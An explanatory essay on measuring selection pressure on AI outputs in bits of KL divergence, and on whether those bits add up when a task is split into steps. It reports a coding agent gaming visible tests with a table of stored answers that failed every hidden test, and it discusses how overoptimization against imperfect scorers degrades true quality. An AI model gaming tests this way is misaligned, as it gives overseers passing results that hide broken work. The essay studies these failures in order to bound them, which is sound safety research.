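# Whether bits of selection add up when a task is split into subtasks

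## What a bit of selection measures

Bits of selection measure how far choosing among an AI system's outputs shifts the results from what the system would produce without selection. Developers constantly make such choices, either by asking a model for several answers and keeping the best one or by rerunning it until an answer passes some check. Some arguments in AI safety put a limit, in bits, on selection, because heavy selection by an imperfect check favours outputs that exploit its flaws. Developers also tend to split large tasks into pieces and check each one, so it matters for any such limit whether splitting a task lowers the number of bits or only the number of attempts.

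A language model that writes programs draws its text at random, so the same request produces different programs on different runs. The *base distribution*, Q, gives the probability Q(y) that the model writes each possible program y, before anyone discards anything. Suppose a developer then runs the programs through a test suite, a set of automatic checks that compare a program's results on sample inputs with known answers. The developer throws away programs that fail and keeps one that passes. This *selection* gives the final program a new distribution, P, in which failing programs have probability zero and passing programs are more likely than under Q.

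The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two. For each output, take the *density ratio* P(y)/Q(y), which is how many times more likely selection has made that output. Take its logarithm, then average over the outputs that come out of the selection:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is in bits. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If selection makes every surviving output twice as likely, the divergence is one bit, and if it makes each four times as likely, the divergence is two bits.

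The number of bits depends on Q as much as on the test. Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early version of the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defining it as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the chance that an unoptimized process would do at least as well. The essay points out that a solution can be very hard for a chimpanzee to find but so obvious to a human that the human would hardly credit it as an achievement. Similarly, a current model routinely writes working sort functions, while random typing is astronomically unlikely to produce one, so the same function might count as a fraction of a bit measured from the model and hundreds of bits measured from random typing.

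### The cost of a pass/fail test

Let p be the *pass probability*, the chance that an unselected output passes the test. Discarding the failures leaves the passing programs in the same proportions to one another and scales all of them up by 1/p. The divergence follows in two lines:

$$P(y)=\frac{Q(y)}{p}\ \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_{y\ \text{passes}}P(y)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

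A test that 1 program in 8 passes applies 3 bits of selection, and a test that 1 in 1,024 passes applies 10. Halving the fraction that passes adds one bit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the same rule for taking the first sample that lands in some chosen set. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, in which a system generates responses until one reaches a threshold score.

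The formula does not depend on what the test checks. A test suite that checks whether a program sorts correctly and an arbitrary rule that accepts only programs whose length is a multiple of eight characters both apply 3 bits of selection if 1 program in 8 passes. The bits measure the size of the shift, not whether it is an improvement.

### Bits are not attempts

With a 1-in-8 test, one developer might get a passing program on the first draw and another might wait until the thirty-first. The expected number of draws is 1/p, here 8, and about 2% of developers will need more than 30. Both developers have selected equally hard because they used the same test, even though the second threw away thirty programs and the first threw away none.

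But the thirty failures leave no mark on the program that finally passes. The chance that a particular passing program y turns up on draw k, after k − 1 failures, is

$$(1-p)^{k-1}\,Q(y)$$

For any given k the first factor is the same for every passing program, so their proportions do not change with the length of the wait. Adding up over all k gives Q(y)/p, the same distribution as before. Both developers hold a draw from it, and in both cases the procedure costs 3 bits. (This does assume that every attempt starts afresh. If the model reads the error messages from its last failure, its next attempt comes from a different base distribution.)

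What a long run of failures does provide is evidence about p, which a developer rarely knows beforehand. Beirami and colleagues turn this into an estimator. If the first pass comes on draw M, compute

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{M-1}$$

The average of this sum over many runs is exactly the natural logarithm of 1/p, which is the divergence in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A pass on the first draw gives an estimate of zero, and a pass on the eighth gives 2.59 nats, or 3.7 bits. Any single estimate can be far off, but for a 1-in-8 test the estimates average 3 bits.

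One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected in the comments that the metric "contains no reference to the number of trials". That is correct, and it makes the measure useful here because it separates how far selection has moved the outputs from how much work the search took. A procedure could in principle reduce the work without changing how far the outputs move. With a single test on a finished output, b bits of selection take 2<sup>b</sup> draws on average, so 10 bits take 1,024 and 20 bits take about a million. The definition of KL divergence doesn't require other procedures to take as many.

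### Picking the best of n

Many scores are graded rather than pass/fail. The usual way to select on a graded score is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. The developer fixes n in advance and then has to work out how many bits of selection that amounts to.

A first guess is log n, since keeping the best of n outputs resembles keeping the top 1/n of the distribution. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the best of n draws often misses the top 1/n. To get it, replace each output's score by its rank u, the fraction of unselected outputs that score below it. For an unselected output, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and this is also the density ratio. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so in natural units

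$$D=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 8 this comes to 1.74 bits, compared with 3 bits for a strict 1-in-8 test. For n = 1,024 it comes to 8.56 bits, compared with 10. The deduction never exceeds one nat. These figures are averages. Under best-of-n, unlike a pass/fail test, the density ratio varies from output to output. Best-of-8 makes the top output almost eight times as likely and a mediocre one less likely.

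For some years researchers treated this formula as an equality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it that way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how hard they had optimized. OpenAI called it exact, provided no single output has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every text they can write has a positive probability. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

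Their example is a model with just two possible outputs, equally likely, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. The better output started at probability one half, and selection can at most double that. So the true value never exceeds one bit, whatever n is, while the formula keeps climbing:

| n | Formula (bits) | True value (bits) |
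|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 2.65 | just under 1 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 | just under 1 |

The gap between the formula and the actual divergence depends on the score. If no two outputs have the same score, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For long texts δ is tiny. With n = 100 and δ at one in a billion, the gap is below 0.00002 nats, which is why Gui and colleagues (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, consider the divergence almost equal to the formula for language models. The gap can be much larger when outputs tie. A test suite that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives thousands of different programs the same score. If the developer picks at random among the tied programs, no program can become more than 1/p times as likely, where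 p is the probability of passing. Best-of-1,024 on a 1-in-8 test then gives a divergence of about 3 bits, while the formula gives 8.56. The formula is still an upper bound for one round of selection, but a loose one in such cases.

### Why anyone budgets bits

Almost every test is incomplete, and the more selection a developer applies with an incomplete test, the larger the share of passing outputs that can be bad. Suppose a model writes an honest solution that passes an easy test 1 time in 8, and a program that cheats the test 1 time in 10,000. Selection on this test takes 3 bits, and about 1 in 1,250 of the passing programs is a cheat. If the task is harder, so that honest solutions also pass only 1 time in 10,000 while cheating is as easy as before, selection takes 12.3 bits and half of the passing programs are cheats. A cap on bits limits how much selection can increase the share of rare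 bad outputs like these, and formal versions of the argument use the cap to derive a bound on harm.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a search making this sort of choice in *SpecBench*. They had coding agents build 30 pieces of systems software against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. In one run, an agent building a C compiler wrote a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score. The agent had also been revising its code against the visible tests, so the result reflects deliberate aim as well as selection. Zhao and colleagues found such outright exploits to be rare. A more common failure was that features worked individually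 but broke when combined. More search did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in the worst cases it often widened the gap.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of increasing selection more cleanly. They let one large model play the part of the true judge, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and selected outputs by the imitations. As the divergence grew, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted the curve

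$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D}$$

where R is the gain in true score, D is in nats, and α and β depend on the imitation. On this curve the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and every further nat makes the outputs worse. They chose the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it in advance on a run up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The rise and fall is still a live enough problem that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a method for mitigating it.

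A few bits of selection can also help when the judge is good. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks in a computer terminal. A second, more capable model chose each action by judging which candidate was likely to make genuine progress. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10%, and the agents also got better at following instructions, debugging and testing. The second model did not use the final tests to choose actions, so the gain did not come from picking whatever happened to pass them.

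A bit count doesn't measure danger by itself either. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score higher, used far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. They add that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small budget. A budget in bits makes most sense when people already have reason to trust the base distribution and the count includes all the selection that took place.

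Splitting a task bears on that second condition. Most of the selection above is among complete attempts, which is *whole-task selection*. Bhandari and colleagues instead choose among up to eight candidate actions at every turn of a long task. Each choice can make an action at most eight times as likely, so it uses at most 3 bits, but a long task has many turns. Developers can do something similar by testing each subtask as they finish it, keeping what passed and retrying only the step that failed. Both are *stepwise selection*. Suppose a program has five parts. One developer regenerates the entire program until a version passes all the tests, and another gets each part through its own tests before starting the next. If both finish with a program that passes everything, have they used the same number of bits?

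## Independent subtasks: the same bits from far fewer samples

Bits of selection add up across subtasks as long as the model writes each part independently of the others and the program passes exactly when all five parts do. Both developers then use the same number of bits, but the one who works part by part needs a tiny fraction of the samples. The proof uses the *chain rule* for KL divergence, which writes the bits of a finished output as a sum over the steps that produced it.

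### The chain rule

Suppose a program has two parts, x and then y. Before selection, the model writes x with probability Q(x) and follows it with y with probability Q(y|x), so it writes the pair with probability Q(x)Q(y|x). The distribution of selected programs factors in the same way, into P(x)P(y|x). The density ratio of the complete program is therefore a product:

$$\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\cdot\frac{P(y|x)}{Q(y|x)}$$

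Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the selected programs gives the chain rule for two steps:

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}+\sum_x P(x)\sum_y P(y|x)\log_2\frac{P(y|x)}{Q(y|x)}$$

The first term is the divergence of the first part alone. The second term is the divergence of the second part given the first, averaged over the selected first parts. If that divergence is 1 bit for half of the selected first parts and 3 bits for the other half, the second term is 2 bits.

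For k parts, treat the first k − 1 as a single block, split off the last part with the two-step rule, and repeat on the block. Writing $y_{<i}$ for everything before part i, this gives

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[D\big(P(y_i|y_{<i})\,\|\,Q(y_i|y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

*Sampling Decisions* (Chertkov, Behjoo and Ahn, 2025) uses this form for objects built one component at a time. The chain rule also has a computer-checked proof. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes it as a highlight of a project to formalize such results in the proof checker Lean.

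The derivation is a way of accounting for a given pair of distributions. It doesn't assume that the steps are independent or that anyone tested them separately. To compare the two developers, we also need to know whether they end up with the same P.

### Two procedures, one distribution

Independence means that the base distribution is a product, $Q(y_1,\dots,y_k)=Q_1(y_1)\cdots Q_k(y_k)$, so what the model writes in one part doesn't affect what it writes in another. Let $p_i$ be the pass probability of part $i$.

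Under whole-task selection, the developer generates all k parts and keeps the program only if every part passes. By independence this happens with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$, so each passing program becomes more likely by the inverse of that number:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\frac{Q_1(y_1)\cdots Q_k(y_k)}{p_1\cdots p_k}$$

Under stepwise selection, the developer redraws part i until it passes, which gives each passing version of it the probability $Q_i(y_i)/p_i$. The developer does this separately for every part, so the probability of a complete program is the product of these fractions. That product is the formula above. The two procedures have exactly the same output distribution, and both cost

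$$D(P\|Q)=\log_2\frac{1}{p_1\cdots p_k}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Someone who saw only the finished programs could never tell which developer had made them, no matter how many they saw. Every property of the programs is equally common in both sets, including flaws that none of the tests check for.

Both conditions matter, and independence often fails in practice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that one wrong step makes an agent's next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The condition on the tests fails if parts that pass on their own can still clash when joined, which Zhao and colleagues found to be common in coding agents. If the finished program must also pass a test of how the parts fit together, the sum above does not include that test.

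A similar result holds for some graded scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that when a sequence's score is the average of its independent symbols' scores, ideal reweighting gives the same score for the same divergence whether it is applied symbol by symbol or to entire sequences.

### Five steps at one in eight

Suppose each of the five parts passes its test 1 time in 8. Each part requires 3 bits of selection, so the program requires 15. A complete attempt passes with probability 1/8<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 32,768, and log<sub>2</sub> 32,768 is also 15.

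A developer who selects among complete programs needs 32,768 attempts on average. Each has five parts, which makes 163,840 step draws. An obvious economy is to stop as soon as a part fails, throw away the attempt and begin again, a procedure called *restart*. Most attempts then end at the first part. The average attempt uses

$$1+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{64}+\tfrac1{512}+\tfrac1{4096}\approx1.143$$

draws, and the developer still needs 32,768 attempts, so the total comes to about 37,448. Restart doesn't change the output distribution, since it only abandons attempts that would have failed anyway.

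The developer who keeps what passed needs 8 draws per part on average, or 40 in all.

| Procedure | Bits | Average step draws |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task selection | 15 | 163,840 |
| Restart at first failure | 15 | 37,448 |
| Stepwise selection | 15 | 40 |

Whole-task selection and restart both need five lucky draws in a row, so the waiting times multiply. Stepwise selection lets the same five draws come at different times, so the waiting times add instead, which reduces the number of samples needed but not the bits of selection.

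So the previous section's rule that b bits take 2<sup>b</sup> draws holds only when the finished output is tested once, with no tests along the way. With k equally hard steps, each tested separately, the average is k × 2<sup>b/k</sup> step draws. The table below splits the same 15 bits in different ways, assuming that both conditions hold for every split and that the steps are equally long.

| Number of steps | Bits per step | Average step draws | Text generated, in program lengths |
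|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 5 | 96 | 32 |
| 5 | 3 | 40 | 8 |
| 15 | 1 | 30 | 2 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few cuts. The saving also depends on how evenly the cuts divide the difficulty. If four of the five parts pass half the time and the last passes 1 time in 2,048, the total is still 15 bits, but stepwise selection now takes 2,056 draws on average, nearly all of them on the last part.

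*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap more generally. The running time of whole-output selection grows with the largest density ratio of any complete output. With an exact test of partial outputs, step-by-step selection reaches the same distribution in a time that grows with the largest density ratio of any single step, multiplied by the number of steps and some logarithmic factors. In the example, the ratio for complete outputs is 32,768, while the single-step ratio times the number of steps is 8 × 5 = 40. The paper points out that a ratio of at most 2 per step can compound to 2<sup>H</sup> over H steps, so the saving can be exponential in the length of the task.

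### Why the bits add up

The per-step bits sum to the total because information theorists have required this of their measures from the start, not because of anything specific to AI systems. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to measure how uncertain someone is about which of several events will happen. He required that breaking a choice into successive choices leave the total uncertainty unchanged, once each later choice is weighted by how often it comes up.

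His example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing among them directly carries 1.46 bits of uncertainty. The same choice can be made in two steps, starting with a fair coin toss, which carries 1 bit. Heads gives the first outcome, and tails leads to a choice between the other two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. This second choice carries 0.92 bits but is needed only half the time, so it adds 0.46 bits on average, and the total is again 1.46.

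Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, only the formula −Σ p log p meets this requirement together with two milder ones, that the measure vary continuously with the probabilities and that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. He wrote that the theorem served to lend "a certain plausibility" to his definitions, and that their real justification would lie in their implications.

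Shannon's entropy describes a single distribution, while bits of selection compare two. *A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) proves the matching result for KL divergence, also called relative entropy. Any measure that obeys the chain rule must be KL divergence up to a constant factor if it ignores how the outcomes are labelled, gives zero when the two distributions are the same, and is measurable (a weak technical condition).

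One step of Leinster's proof is almost the two-part program again. Let L(a) be the cost of keeping only the outputs in some set that has probability a. Suppose a fraction a of programs pass one test, and a fraction b of those also pass another. Keeping the programs that pass both costs L(ab). Keeping those that pass the first test costs L(a), and narrowing them down with the other test costs L(b). Both routes end with the same programs, so

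$$L(ab)=L(a)+L(b)$$

Among measurable functions, only multiples of the logarithm satisfy this equation. The rule that a pass/fail test takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits of selection therefore follows from requiring a measure that adds up.

With other measures of the shift, the scores for the parts don't sum to the total. Leinster also treats a family of measures related to KL divergence, one of which equals 1/p − 1 for a pass/fail test. On this measure, a single 1-in-8 part scores 7, but the five parts together score 32,767 rather than 35. The two developers would still have equal scores on this or any other measure, because their programs have the same distribution. The logarithm only makes it possible to find the total by adding the parts, which is useful for keeping a running tally of bits against a budget.

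### Simon's safe

Simon (1962) gave the classic statement of the saving in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, combinations, and a blind search tries half of them on average, "fifty billion billion" in Simon's words. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each, and open the safe in about 500 tries.

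Simon's arithmetic is right to within rounding (the exact average with clicks is 505). His figures are about half of what the formulas above would give because a methodical burglar never tries the same setting twice, whereas a model that draws at random may repeat one. The clicks greatly reduce the number of tries but don't change the number of bits. Finding one setting out of 100 takes 6.64 bits, so ten dials take 66.4 bits, the same as finding one combination out of 10<sup>20</sup>.

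Simon made much the same point about evolution. In an earlier estimate, Jacobson had assumed that the expected time for a complex system to arise was inversely proportional to its probability, and so exponential in its information content, which made evolution look too slow to be likely. Simon replied that stable intermediate forms cut the time enormously. He added that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one did, so the amount of information can't determine the speed.

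His paper also has a parable about two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and keep having to stop to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count of the parts each man has to place gives a ratio nearer 2,000, with 2.3 million parts for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora. Hora gets nearly all of the benefit even though he secures his work only every ten parts.

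Simon credited the safe example to D. P. Simon and warned that it may exaggerate the saving, because it treats every combination as equally probable. Real problem-solvers start with a base distribution that already gives good answers a fair chance, so they need fewer bits of selection.

### A million steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task about as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. When earlier tests asked models for the complete solution in one go, the models' success rate collapsed beyond five or six disks.

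Meyerson and colleagues instead made a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call supplied the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that broke the required format or ran past 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), because rambling answers were more likely to be wrong. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

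The model's error rate on a single move was about 1 in 1,000. If errors are independent and occur at exactly that rate, an unselected run gets every move right with probability 0.999<sup>1,048,575</sup>, or about 1 in 2<sup>1,513</sup>. A flawless run therefore represents about 1,500 bits of selection, which no one could reach by whole-task selection. But with a perfect test for each move, stepwise selection would need only about 1,050 draws beyond the million or so that the puzzle needs anyway, an increase of 0.1%. A developer who judged the amount of selection by the number of retries would greatly underestimate it.

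Voting takes more draws than a perfect test would, because every move needs at least three answers. If a single answer is right with probability p and all the errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then voting to a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At p = 0.999, a lead of two would give the full run only about a 35% chance of having no errors, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of samples grows as s ln s.

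The cost grows much faster if each call has to produce several moves. Meyerson and colleagues put the total at approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where c is the cost of generating one move and m is the number of moves per call. At p = 0.999, and with the lead held at three, calls of 1,000 moves cost about 2.7 times as much in total as calls of one move. Calls of 10,000 moves cost about 22,000 times as much. The exponential cost of whole-task selection comes back as the pieces get longer.

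Voting, which *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes as "stochastic redundancy", differs from a pass/fail test. A test checks an answer against some standard of correctness, so it can find the right answer even when the model rarely gives it. Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model gives the right move a third of the time and the same wrong move otherwise. A reliable test finds the right move in three draws on average, which amounts to 1.6 bits of selection. Voting until one move leads by three picks the wrong move 89% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes that error more likely. In the Towers of Hanoi, the right answer was almost always the most common one, so voting shifted the outputs about as far as a perfect test would have.

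*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still cites the million-step run as its example of splitting with local error correction, but follow-up work has shown that the result depended heavily on the puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried one-move calls with the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of n pieces in (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. This task is far shorter, with 195 moves at n = 13, yet OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time, and consistently so. GPT-5.2 solved every run at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16. A particular move that the model gets wrong explains this pattern more easily than length does.

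Pushkin and Abbé partly fixed this by having the model work out several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, then vote on the whole sequence. That brought o4-mini to 76% at n = 13 and GPT-5.2 to 100% at n = 15. The failure came from the voting, so it is weak evidence against stepwise selection itself. When the model gets a move right only 1 time in 10, voting fails, but a reliable test can find the right move in about ten draws, which is 3.3 bits of selection.

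### A reliable test for every part

Simon's burglar has a click for each dial, and the clicks are never wrong. A developer who selects among complete programs can make do with one good test of the finished product, whereas stepwise selection requires a good test for every part. Suppose that in the five-part example each test accepts all the good parts, still 1 in 8, but also lets through 1 in 100 of the bad ones. About 6.5% of the accepted parts are then bad, and about 29% of the finished programs contain at least one. (Whole-task selection with the same five tests gives the same 29%, since the two procedures still share one distribution.)

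Small errors can also build up when the test is a graded estimate of how promising an unfinished output is. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with random strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string passes if it contains no c. Exact selection leaves a and b equally common. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a, 52.4% of the letters come out as a, too small a bias to notice in a short string. But a string of 1,000 letters then contains 524 a's on average instead of 500, and the distance between the actual and intended distributions grows with the square root of the length until the two barely overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a sampler that sometimes erases its latest steps and tries again can avoid this build-up for a broad class of errors.

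Practical systems also limit retries. In *LATTS* (2025), a method for step-by-step reasoning, a verifier scores each proposed step and the system redraws rejected steps. If no step passes within a fixed number of trials, the system may go back to an earlier step, restart, stop, or accept the best of the failures. With parts that pass 1 time in 8 and a limit of 20 draws each, about 30% of five-part programs would hit the limit at least once. Restarting at that point preserves the distribution and the 15 bits but requires more draws. Accepting the best failure preserves neither, because some finished programs then fail the tests.

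## Graded scores: splitting allows more selection for the same effort

A pass/fail test fixes the target distribution, and a developer who splits the task reaches it with fewer draws. A graded score doesn't fix a target, so the developer has to decide how hard to select, usually by choosing n for best-of-n. The same n applies far more selection when it is used on every part of a task than when it is used once on the finished result.

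### The highest score for a given number of bits

Some ways of selecting on a score use fewer bits than others. The most economical is *ideal reweighting*, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score r(y):

$$P^*(y)=\frac{Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and λ sets the strength of the selection. A large λ leaves the base distribution almost unchanged, while a small λ moves nearly all the probability onto the top-scoring outputs. If the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, shrinking λ towards zero removes the failures and leaves the passing outputs in their original proportions, so the pass/fail test is a limiting case.

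To see why nothing beats this, take any other distribution P and compare it with P\*. In nats, the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D(P\|P^*)=D(P\|Q)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[r]}{\lambda}+\ln Z$$

The left side is never negative, so D(P‖Q) is at least E<sub>P</sub>[r]/λ − ln Z, with equality only when P is P\*. Any procedure that reaches the same average score as P\* therefore needs at least as many bits.

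Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because that would mean scoring every possible text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* approximates the ideal distribution by drawing n outputs and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e<sup>r/λ</sup>. The divergence between the result and the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-n is the extreme case that always picks the highest-scoring output.

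### One symbol at a time, or the entire block

Now let the output be a block of m symbols that the model draws independently, and let the block's score be the average of its symbols' scores. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the ideal reweighting of the block splits into one factor per symbol:

$$P^*(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{Q(y_i)\,e^{r(y_i)/(m\lambda)}}{Z_i}$$

Each factor is the ideal reweighting of a single symbol, with mλ in place of λ. Reweighting the block and reweighting the symbols separately produce the same distribution, and therefore the same average score and number of bits.

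The cost of sampling is another matter. Take 100 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and suppose a developer wants an average of 0.75. Drawing each symbol twice and keeping the higher value does it, because the result is 0 only if both draws are 0. A symbol with two values has only one distribution that averages 0.75, so in this case best-of-2 is also the ideal reweighting. Each symbol costs

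$$\tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2}+\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2}\approx0.189\text{ bits}$$

and the string costs 18.9 bits and 200 symbol draws.

The developer could instead select whole blocks, generating strings until one contains at least 75 ones. About 1 string in 3.5 million does, so this takes 21.8 bits of selection and about 350 million symbol draws. Best-of-n on whole blocks is no quicker, since n must be about 3.6 million for the best string to average 75 ones.

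The threshold takes 2.9 more bits because it is stricter than requiring an average of 0.75. Strings that pass it contain 75.5 ones on average, which accounts for about 0.7 bits. The other 2.2 bits come from excluding every string with fewer than 75 ones. Symbol-by-symbol selection allows a string with 73 ones as long as others have 77, and about 45% of its strings have fewer than 75.

A developer who needs at least 75 ones every time could make strings by best-of-2 and discard those that fall short. This takes about 360 symbol draws on average, a millionth of the effort of the whole-block search, but it uses 24.7 bits of selection, more than the task requires, because the surviving strings average 78 ones.

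The gap in effort between selecting whole blocks and selecting symbol by symbol grows exponentially with length. Averages over long strings cluster tightly around their mean, so blocks with unusually high averages are very rare. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives that raising the average of an m-symbol block by ε takes on the order of e<sup>2mε²</sup> blocks or more. For ε = 0.25, that is about 270,000 blocks at 100 symbols (the true figure is higher, as above) and 72 billion at 200 symbols. Best-of-2 on each symbol takes only 200 draws at 100 symbols and 400 at 200. The paper acknowledges that real language models don't draw their symbols independently and that real scores almost certainly don't add up this way. Selecting symbol by symbol also requires a score at every symbol, which takes a lot of compute if the score comes from another large model.

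### A ceiling for blockwise best-of-n

In practice, developers who split a graded task mostly use *blockwise best-of-n*. The model writes n candidates for the next block of text, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the model continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove a ceiling on its divergence that does not need independent blocks or additive scores:

$$D(P\|Q)\le\mathbb{E}_P[\text{number of blocks}]\times\left(\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

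The bracket is the single-round bound for best-of-n. The proof peels off one block at a time:

1. By the chain rule, the divergence of the full output is the divergence of the first block plus the average divergence of everything after it.
2. The first block is the result of one round of best-of-n, so its divergence is at most the single-round bound.
3. If the output ends there, nothing remains to count. Otherwise the rest of the output comes from the same procedure with a longer starting text, and the same argument applies to it.

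The single-round bound holds for any base distribution and any score, so the bounds for each block add up even if later blocks depend on earlier ones or the scores of unfinished text are poor. They no longer simply add if the system goes back and redoes a block it has already chosen.

The expected number of blocks is an average over *selected* outputs. If a score favours long answers, selection makes the answers longer, and each extra block adds another round of selection, which raises the score's ceiling.

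The ceiling can be well above the true value when candidates often coincide. For the 100 binary symbols, the ceiling is 27.9 bits and the true value is 18.9.

### Eight drafts or eight candidates per part

Suppose the developer of the five-part program now has graded scores and can generate eight programs' worth of text. They could write eight complete programs and keep the best, which allows at most 1.7 bits of selection. Or they could write eight candidates for each part in turn and keep the best each time, which takes the same amount of text but raises the maximum fivefold, to 8.7 bits. A complete program can become at most 8 times as likely under the first procedure and up to 8<sup>5</sup>, or 32,768, times as likely under the second.

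The table shows how quickly the ceiling rises as the developer splits the same program into more parts. The last column gives the number of complete attempts that would allow the same number of bits.

| Parts, with 8 candidates each | Text generated, in program lengths | Bits, at most | Complete attempts for the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.7 | about 1,120 |
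| 20 | 8 | 34.8 | about 79 billion |

So splitting a task can raise the total divergence when the compute budget is fixed. The earlier result that splitting leaves the bits unchanged applies when the developer fixes the target instead of the effort. A safety rule such as "never choose among more than eight candidates" would cap the total bits when the developer selects among attempts at the whole task, but not when the developer selects at each step of a long task.

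The extra selection from splitting also matters for over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n, the true score rises and then falls along a curve that depends on the square root of the divergence. They fitted the curve to complete outputs, but if it also held for blockwise selection, going from one block to five at the same n could take the developer about 2.2 times as far along it, possibly past the peak.

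Some of the extra bits may also be wasted. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so if eight candidates for a part score almost the same, it still keeps the top one and uses up to 1.7 bits. Ideal reweighting would barely change their probabilities. If only one of the five parts affects the score much, best-of-8 on every part uses up to 8.7 bits, and about 7 of them select for differences that hardly matter.

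### Measured trade-offs

Early experiments on blockwise selection set the pattern for later ones. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from several generations ago. They trained a second model to predict a finished reply's score from an unfinished version, and used its predictions to choose among candidate blocks. They then plotted the benefit of selection against its divergence and compared the curve with that of whole-response best-of-n.

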